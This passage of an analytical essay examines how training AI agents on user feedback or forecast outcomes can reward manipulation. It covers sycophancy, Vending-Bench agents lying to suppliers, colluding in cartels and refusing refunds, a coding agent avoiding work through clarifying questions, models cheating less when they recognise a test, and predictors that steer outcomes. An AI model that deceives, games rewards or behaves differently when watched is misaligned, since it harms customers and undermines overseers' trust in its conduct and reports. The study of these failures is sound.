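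Qwen's social media disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase far too large to be chance. It also came with the largest competitive gain in the study, 7.5 points above an even split. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

The paper's abstract pairs each competitive gain with a rise in bad behaviour, but two of the three pairings combine figures from different models. In sales, the 6.3-point gain comes from the Llama model that imitated winners, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise reported in the abstract comes from the other trained Llama model. In elections, the gain comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The general pattern still holds, since bad behaviour increased in 18 of the table's 20 comparisons, though these comparisons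 share models and test items and so are not independent.

Both exceptions are Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one form of training and to 5.53% with the other. Llama started with much more disinformation than Qwen, and the more elaborate training left both models at around 5%. Training may move a model towards the amount of made-up content its audience likes, whether the model starts above or below that amount, but this is a guess based on only two models.

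El and Zou also tested one result on people. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one from the original Llama and one from a Llama trained to predict the audience's thoughts, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. So persuasiveness learned from simulated buyers can carry over to real ones. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.60% of this model's pitches, so by that measure most of its persuasiveness did not come from false claims.

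*Moloch's Bargain* did not include delayed outcomes. Its buyers never received a product, and its voters never found out how a candidate performed in office. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers marked down the deceptive assistant only after they learned what they had bought. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence about rewarding first impressions, as a company would if it trained on forecasts of renewal. It is weaker evidence about rewarding actual renewals.

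### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users object when it fails to do what they need, so each attempt to game the reward becomes in effect a bug report. The company's results suggest that training on live users can improve a product. In comparisons with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

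The argument is most convincing when users notice a fault soon and can tell what caused it. Programmers are in a good position to do this, because bad code often fails as soon as they run it. But Cursor noticed the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users. A programmer who gets a sensible question has little reason to suspect that the model is avoiding work. Jackson and colleagues also write, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. But both exploits arose because the reward didn't capture what users want.

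The speed of the response also matters. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so Cursor can react to a fault within a version or two. If a fault took a week to appear, as a slow memory leak on a customer's server might, Cursor could release more than 30 versions before then. If it took a year, as with a security hole that nobody attacks at first, Cursor could release about 1,750.

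An April 2025 update to ChatGPT was a much larger test of whether users catch a bad change. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

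OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

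The trial with real users failed to expose the problem partly because it measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so a model that has learned to earn good ratings will tend to pass. The support company would make the same mistake if it trained an agent on first-week satisfaction and then compared versions by the same measure. Two days of monitoring after the full release were enough to show the fault, which supports Cursor's side of the argument. But by then the model was running in a product with 500 million weekly users. Its flattery was also obvious in single replies, whereas a model that treated only 2% of users badly might have passed this stage too.

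It is unclear how much of the change the ratings caused. The same update altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI describes user ratings as a likely contributor, but this is its early assessment of its own mistake, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. Williams and colleagues' simulations make the explanation more plausible, because they changed only the ratings.

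### What a longer delay would change

In an earlier post about the same episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret. For example, someone the chatbot encouraged to quit their job may be delighted that evening but much less happy three months later.

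But a later measurement also gives the model more to influence. Suppose a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot for reassurance and sees less of their friends. After six months they may report being very satisfied, partly because they depend on it. Unlike a rating on the first evening, a rating at six months rewards the model for creating that dependence.

Cursor also expects to wait longer for feedback. As agents take on bigger tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect them to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. The company would then get fewer responses, but each would concern a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This is an advantage because putting off every risky edit no longer helps an agent if the user judges whether the whole task is done. But the agent would also take many more steps that the user never looks at. A few hours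 is still short enough for the feedback to reach the version that did the work, or the next one, so the plan doesn't yet involve the long wait for a renewal.

Several researchers expect manipulation to get worse as rewards cover longer periods, but there is little evidence on this from language models. Williams and colleagues made exploratory runs with up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the models behaved no worse than those trained on one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The result is compatible with that view but doesn't support it. Ten turns of one conversation are also very different from a year of contact with a customer who has time to think and other sources of information.

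### Agents told to maximise a year's profit

The evidence with the longest horizons comes from tests in which the model isn't trained on the outcome. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the final balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

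Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares some of the strongest models of September 2026. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the correct figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
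|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

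Some of Opus 5.5's lies worked. On day 6 of one run, it was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and not received. The competing supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its price history. If a developer trained a model on the final balance, training would reward and strengthen lies like the first.

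In the table, the most profitable model never lied and the least profitable of the five lied repeatedly, so the table doesn't show that misconduct is the way to win. Comparisons within one model family suggest more strongly that misconduct raises earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and less price-fixing than before, but the model also earned less than its predecessors. Opus 5.5 likewise gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5. Successive models differ in many other ways, though, so better conduct may not be why they earned less.

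The conduct of Claude models has also improved and then worsened across releases. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Opus 4.8 was honest. Claude Fable 5, which followed it, invented a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 then fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Since the task stayed much the same, these differences presumably come from how Anthropic trained each model, but the benchmark can't show which part of the training was responsible.

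These runs are weaker evidence about delayed outcomes than the training experiments. They show that a capable model with a profit goal will sometimes deceive people without being rewarded for it in that task, but they can't show that rewarding yearly profit teaches deception, because the model received no such reward. The instruction to do whatever it takes may also lead a model to treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is allowed. And although the score arrives after a year, it only adds up the effects of individual actions, and most of the reported misconduct takes effect quickly, as when a supplier believes a false quote and lowers the price within days.

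Models may also behave differently because they recognise the simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from 新智元, relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It identified a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as possible exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

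*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a coding environment built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, good conduct in a simulated business will become weaker evidence about conduct in a real one.

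Andon Labs has begun to test agents in real markets, where this problem should be smaller. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own businesses and compete to make real profits. The first fifteen businesses on the leaderboard have made twelve sales in total, and all have lost money. A developer who wanted to train models on those profits would so far have almost nothing to train on, and would have to use a forecast instead.

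## Does retraining the predictor on new results solve the problem?

Once the overpromising agent's first customers reach their renewal date, the support company can refit its overly optimistic predictor to their renewal decisions. In the earlier example, about 58% of the satisfied customers and 40% of the rest renewed, so the refitted predictor forecasts those rates for the two groups. Its average forecast is 56%, the same as the actual renewal rate, so it is calibrated again.

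The agent still gains by overpromising. When a customer needs a missing feature, an honest answer earns a reward of 0.40 and a false promise earns 0.58, even though the promise lowers that customer's chance of renewing from 40% to 30%. Retraining has cut the extra reward for lying from 0.40 to 0.18, but standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the smaller gap has the same effect on training. The agent keeps overpromising, and refitting the predictor again produces the same two forecasts.

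Retraining would work better if the predictor also used the transcript. A year of results would show that customers who got these false promises renewed at 30%, so the retrained predictor would score a false promise below an honest answer. Retraining can therefore remove a manipulation that leaves a recognisable trace in the record, but it works much less well when the manipulated record looks like a good one.

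### Predictions that change their own data

A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. Their theory describes a predictive model by its parameters θ. It adds a *distribution map* D(θ), the distribution of records and outcomes that results from using the model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

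PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over records *z* from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error of a forecast. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model even if a different one would do better once in use.

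Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25, so it forecasts 75% and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.33, so it forecasts 83% when the true probability is 77%. Its expected squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the higher forecast biases the coin further toward heads and so makes it easier to predict.

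Repeated retraining picks, in each round, the model with the lowest loss on the data from the previous round:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

Starting from θ = 0, the coin forecaster moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges like this if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ (*strong convexity*). Its gradient must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the model. Finally, a change of one unit in θ must move the data distribution by at most ε, where ε < γ/β. There is then exactly one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by εβ/γ or less. If that ratio is 0.5, four rounds remove at least 93.75% of the distance.

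If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the predictor weights logins heavily, so the agent learns to send login reminders. Logins then stop indicating loyalty, and the retrained predictor gives them no weight. The agent stops sending reminders, logins indicate loyalty again, and the next predictor goes back to using them.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes most of these conditions, but its solution is a random mixture of models instead of a single model. The paper studies algorithms that update a model after each new observation. Such an algorithm has *no regret* if, over a long run, its average loss becomes no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent has this property when the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer keeps all the models from a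 no-regret run and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would predict better, on average, on the data the mixture produces. This holds however strongly people respond to the predictions.

Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, can also be a no-regret method. In an example where ordinary retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever, this method settles close to the optimal value of one half. But the guarantee covers only stability, and Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

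### How well the theory fits an agent in training

In the support company's case, the predictor affects customers through the agent. The company trains the agent against predictor θ, the agent talks to customers, and the customers' records and renewals make up D(θ). The case fits the theory exactly if the company starts from the same original model each time, trains it the same way, and serves the same kinds of customers. Using the same predictor twice then gives the same distribution of data, as the theory requires. The theory also covers strategic classification as a special case.

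Companies usually continue training the agent they already have, which makes the match less close. An agent that learned to overpromise under one predictor may keep doing so when trained against the next, so the data depend on the whole sequence of predictors. Farina and Perdomo have a version of their theorem for this case. It guarantees that no fixed predictor would have done better over the whole sequence, but not that the sequence converges.

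The convergence conditions are also hard to justify for language models. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, and a small change in the predictor can reverse which of two similar replies training favours. After several hundred updates, two nearly identical predictors might produce quite different agents.

A bigger problem for the company is that the theory's objective, performative risk, measures prediction error, whereas the company wants renewals. If the agent drove away every customer, a forecast of 0% would always be right, and the predictor would be both stable and optimal under the theory.

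### Learning and steering

A model can lower its performative risk by predicting the current data better or by changing the data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate these with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use, and let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of a new model θ on the data that φ produces. Then:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The term R(φ, θ) measures *learning*, or how well the new model predicts data from the current population. The bracket measures *steering*, or how much the loss changes because the new model changes the population. Moving the coin forecaster from its stable value to its optimal value raises the learning term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the new model is worse at predicting the old coin. But the steering term is −0.0111, which brings the total loss down to 0.1833.

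Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction applies to other objectives too, including the agent's reward. A support agent can get more reward by learning which customers would welcome a yearly plan and offering it to them, or by making customers rely on the agent for tasks they used to do themselves. The formula doesn't show whether the influence is acceptable.

*Performative power* is the largest average change a firm can cause in people's data by any action available to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that it limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of only learning from their data. In their market model, personalised decisions increase a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. A support agent that writes a different reply to every customer personalises about as much as a firm can. Retraining the predictor improves its fit to the current population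 but does not limit the agent's power over that population.

### Accurate forecasts from a manipulated record

Economists have long studied a version of this problem in which nobody is deceived. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models an employee whose ability becomes known gradually through their performance. Employers pay according to the output they expect, so the employee has reason to influence what employers learn. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) applies Holmström's idea, which economists call *signal jamming*, to managers who boost current earnings to raise the share price.

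A simple version fits the support agent. Suppose the first week's record is

record = quality of service + manipulation *m* + noise

Quality and noise have equal variance, so if a record is one unit better than expected, the best guess is that quality is half a unit better. The agent's reward is the forecast minus a penalty of *m*²/2. This could be a KL penalty, which in the simplest cases grows with the square of the change in behaviour. Increasing the manipulation *m* raises the forecast at a rate of 0.5 and the penalty at a rate of *m*, so the agent does best at *m* = 0.5.

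| Manipulation the predictor allows for | Agent's manipulation | Average forecast error | Agent's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the company fits the predictor to honest records and then freezes it, its forecasts are 0.25 too high. A retrained predictor subtracts 0.5 from every record before estimating quality, so its forecasts are right on average. The agent is now worse off than if it had never manipulated anything, but if it stopped, its forecast would fall by 0.25 and it would save only 0.125 in costs. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma because managers would prefer a world without inflated earnings, but each of them loses by being the only honest one.

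Retraining fails here because it changes the forecast's constant term but not its slope, which determines how much the agent gains from manipulation. A more informative record strengthens the incentive. If the first week were less noisy and the forecast moved by 0.8 of any surprise, the agent would choose *m* = 0.8. Retraining does lower the slope when manipulation varies unpredictably between customers, because the record is then a weaker guide to quality. This is why the reward for a false promise fell from 40 points to 18 in the satisfaction example.

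The most accurate predictor isn't necessarily the best one to use as a reward. The company could deliberately set a lower slope. If forecasts moved by only a quarter of any surprise, the agent would choose *m* = 0.25, and the loss from manipulation would fall from 0.125 to 0.031. With quality and noise each having a variance of 1, the variance of the forecast's error would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. But retraining for accuracy would return the slope to a half. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by treating the reward model's designer as a leader and the policy as a follower. The best reward to train on differs from the user's true reward, because some exaggeration counteracts the original model's biases.

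Stein's result depends on investors being unable to see the manipulation. They can see whether a company builds a factory, but extra spending on client service looks to them like higher operating costs. If a manager sells 5% of their shares each year, the discount rate is 10%, and the market treats half of any earnings surprise as permanent, Stein's formula implies that the manager will turn down investments that investors can't see unless they return at least about 45% a year. Any return above 10% would benefit the firm.

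The comparison with managers has limits. Stein's managers calculate their best response, whereas training keeps the support agent at *m* = 0.5 because replies with slightly more or less manipulation earn less reward. The hidden action can also help the employer, as effort does in Holmström's model.

### What retraining has achieved in experiments

Retraining helps when labels arrive quickly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model through four rounds. In each round they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, fitted a new reward model, and trained the policy against it. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. In the first round, that model's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round,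 policies that restarted from the original model still scored above zero at that distance.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the researchers tried. Fitting the reward model to the preferences from all rounds worked best, and much better than fitting it to only the latest round's preferences. This agrees with the theoretical result about retraining on all past data.

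Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was also the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A company that keeps training the same agent while it improves the predictor may therefore be unable to undo the damage from earlier overoptimisation. But restarting discards any useful behaviour the agent has learned.

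*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from training on counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on exploits the researchers had already found did not prevent reward hacking. The new model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons was almost the same as the old one's (78.61% against 78.48%), so that test didn't show whether the model could withstand further training. Adding penalties for specific patterns as they appeared during training led to better responses. Such a penalty could help the support company because the company can add it without waiting for renewals. But it can only target behaviour that has already appeared in the agent's replies and that a person or model has recognised as a problem.

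Retraining can also make the problem worse if the new results are corrupt. If the support agent has learned to obstruct cancellation, for example, a predictor retrained on the billing records will give obstruction a higher score. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) explains that a reward model that keeps learning from hacked rewards will learn to predict the hack. Freezing the model avoids this but leaves its errors open to exploitation. In one run with a frozen model, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, although this happened with only one random seed.

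Improving the predictor shifts the agent's incentive from exploiting the forecast towards influencing the recorded result. Updating the predictor and the policy together may also hide the remaining problem because, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the two can settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

### How delay slows the correction

Wolf and colleagues could label a policy's answers as soon as the policy wrote them. If the support company waits a year for each set of renewals, four rounds take at least four years. During each wait, it has to decide whether to keep training the agent. If it does, the predictor it fits next January will be based on results from this January's agent, which will have changed by then.

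*DT-GOL* (2026) states the general problem. With a delay of *L* steps, a learner at step *t* has outcomes only up to step *t* − *L*, and only inputs after that. It can still detect from the recent inputs that something has changed. The support company would notice within days that first-week satisfaction had risen from 50% to 90%, but it would not know why.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how delayed labels affect the accuracy of image classifiers when the data gradually change. In a task that involved working out a photo's location, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. The paper also tested 12 existing methods that use the newer, unlabelled images as well. With the same amount of computing, none did better than training on the late labels alone.

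Their own method did better, by training again on old labelled images that resembled the newest ones. The support company could also give more weight to old conversations that resemble the current agent's, but if the current agent makes false promises and earlier agents never did, it would have no similar conversations to use. Its data also change in a more harmful way, because training moves the agent specifically towards replies that the predictor overrates, whereas the photos changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

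Suppose training takes 30 days to find a new way of inflating the forecast, and the company fixes each one as soon as the first results arrive. The agent will have a working exploit about 19% of the time if results take a week, and about 92% of the time if they take a year. With a one-year delay, an agent might overpromise from February until the following February, then learn in March to leave out price rises, which the company would discover a year later.

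Theoretical guarantees also weaken when outcomes arrive late. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of *n* rounds by rotating through *n* copies of its algorithm, each learning only from its own rounds. With daily rounds and a year's delay, each of 365 copies would learn from one day a year. The limit on an algorithm's total regret over *T* rounds grows as *T*^(2/3), so the 365 copies together would need 365 times as many days to reach the same average guarantee as one copy without the delay. This construction is simple, and a method that shared data between copies might do better. But Farina and Perdomo's result also relies on seeing the loss for each prediction, so late outcomes would slow that kind of correction too.

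The company can get some information sooner. Customers who cancel in March provide a label in March, and a forecast on day 90 can help correct the forecast from day seven. But the agent may have influenced the day-90 record too, and the correction is only as reliable as that record.

The company could also stop training the agent for a year and collect results from a single version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a similar approach *lazy deployment*, in which a developer gathers many observations before releasing the next model. Lazy deployment tends to converge faster than constant updating when predictions strongly affect the data. After a year, the company would have a predictor that fits its current agent. But once training resumed, the agent's behavior would start to differ from the behavior recorded in the predictor's training data, and the next full set of renewals would be another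 year away.

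## Can the predictor itself gain by influencing the outcome?

The support company trains its outcome predictor too, and scores it for accuracy. Renewals themselves don't raise its score, so the predictor has no incentive to inflate its forecasts. But if people act on those forecasts, the predictor can also improve its score by making customers more predictable.

### Why predictable events earn better scores

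A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters maximise their expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The negative Brier score, which Turtel and colleagues used as a training reward, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, the log of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier penalty into two parts, which makes the reason clear. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*:

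expected penalty = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect *q*, the second term is fixed and the predictor can only do better by being more accurate. Otherwise, it can also do better by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a forecast of 50% leaves a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, which gives an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 90% would prompt an account manager to look after the customer, raising the chance of renewal to 90% and reducing the expected penalty to 0.09. The company would be happy with that, but a forecast of 10% might make the staff give up on the customer, reducing the chance of renewal to 10%. The expected penalty would again be 0.09, so the predictor has as much incentive to lose the customer as to keep them.

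People respond to forecasts, even poor ones. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants completed the same choice task five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour to fit the predictions, while its method of predicting stayed the same. The experiment shows that forecasts can bring about their own outcomes, but since this AI did not learn from the results, it does not show that a predictor will learn to exploit this.

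### How far the best forecast can be from the truth

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still correct once announced. There may be more than one fixed point. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct.

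A predictor gets the best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, rather than by making any of these forecasts. By their formula, that announcement makes the true probability of a run about 95%, so the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. A predictor that minimised this penalty would therefore exaggerate the danger and almost certainly cause the run.

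Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 100% is almost never a fixed point. They also limit the size of the error. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score:

error of the best-scoring forecast ≤ influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

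Influence here is the most that the true probability can move when the forecast moves by one point. For the coin whose bias depends on its forecast, the influence is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 83%, which is 33 points from 50%, so the error can be at most 0.2 × 33, or about 7 points. The actual error equals this limit, since the true probability is 77%. With an influence of 0.2, the error can reach 10 points under the Brier score and about 4.5 points under the logarithmic score.

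For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. But the rule must then reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as renewing, downgrading and leaving, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

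These results describe a predictor that has an exact model of how its forecasts affect the world and picks the forecast with the best expected score. They show that the incentive exists, but a real renewal predictor would have to learn about its influence before it could use it.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the unpredictability term from the score. The company could give the same forecast *p* to *n* similar customers, observe the share *r* who renew, and charge the predictor

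(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals (*p* − *q*)², so honest forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero. The predictor no longer gains by making customers predictable. But a self-fulfilling forecast that keeps customers has the same expected penalty as one that loses them, so the company would need another way to prevent the second. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes another class of scoring rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate.

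### Competing predictors

Sometimes no honest forecast exists at all. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast is then wrong, and the Brier score favours the highest one that doesn't trigger the care:

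| Forecast | Extra care? | Actual chance of dying | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment. The predictor can then answer honestly again (a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it), but it can now gain by misleading the hospital. If it answers honestly, the hospital provides the care and the expected penalty is 0.16. If it claims that patients have a 95% chance of dying *with* the care, the hospital doesn't provide it and the expected penalty is 0.09. Nobody finds out that the 95% was false, because no patient gets the care. Boeken and colleagues describe the same trick with traffic, where a false warning of a jam on one road sends drivers to another road that is easier to predict.

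Hudson's solution uses two predictors and scores each by its own accuracy minus the other's. For each treatment, the hospital believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor claims 95% with extra care, the other can report the true 20%. The hospital provides the care, and the honest predictor wins by about 0.56. If both are honest, both score zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses, so neither gains by steering it towards the more predictable one.

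Hudson proves that with two or more such predictors, the hospital always chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that treatment are honest. A scoring rule that isn't zero-sum can guarantee this only if it takes the hospital's preferences into account. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and responds optimally to the others. It doesn't rule out false forecasts about treatments the hospital doesn't choose, but the hospital can discourage these by sometimes choosing at random among the treatments it finds acceptable.

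Forecasts about actions not taken matter if a developer uses them as rewards. A language model might propose several replies to a customer, but the company can send only one and must rely on forecasts for the rest. Hudson warns that rewards from a manipulative predictor would train the model to produce replies whose results are easy to predict instead of replies the developer wants.

Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave each predictor credit for its effect on the choice of action. Without competition, predictors became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned to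 manipulate, and in one version, where the two predictors differed slightly, it did so faster than removing the incentive. The company could try the same approach with two renewal predictors, but it would still wait a year for each score, and its support agent would still gain from high forecasts.

### How selection brings out a hidden incentive

Whether a predictor learns to use its influence depends partly on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient training moves the forecast towards the outcome and ignores the forecast's effect on it, so under suitable conditions training settles on a fixed point, which is also a performatively stable forecast. Policy-gradient methods instead reinforce whichever forecasts scored well, including self-fulfilling ones. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so a language model trained to forecast with it could learn to steer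 events if people acted on its forecasts during training.

Selecting among several predictors can have the same effect, as Krueger and colleagues found in two small tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can accept an extra loss of 0.25 now to make the next step easier.

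The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The test uses a *myopic* agent, whose training counts only the current reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates is in effect giving up reward now to get more later, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

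Learners passed both tests under ordinary training but often failed under *population-based training*, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. They occurred even when replacement happened after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off before the next selection. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher and selection keeps it.

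An outer loop is not always necessary. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, was set to count only immediate rewards, but it still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. These failures required a particular starting point but persisted in much longer runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, which resembles a renewal predictor more closely. The recommender predicted which articles ten types of users would click on. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but the mix of users also changed faster and their interests changed more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. They built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows only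 that population-based training can strengthen it. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

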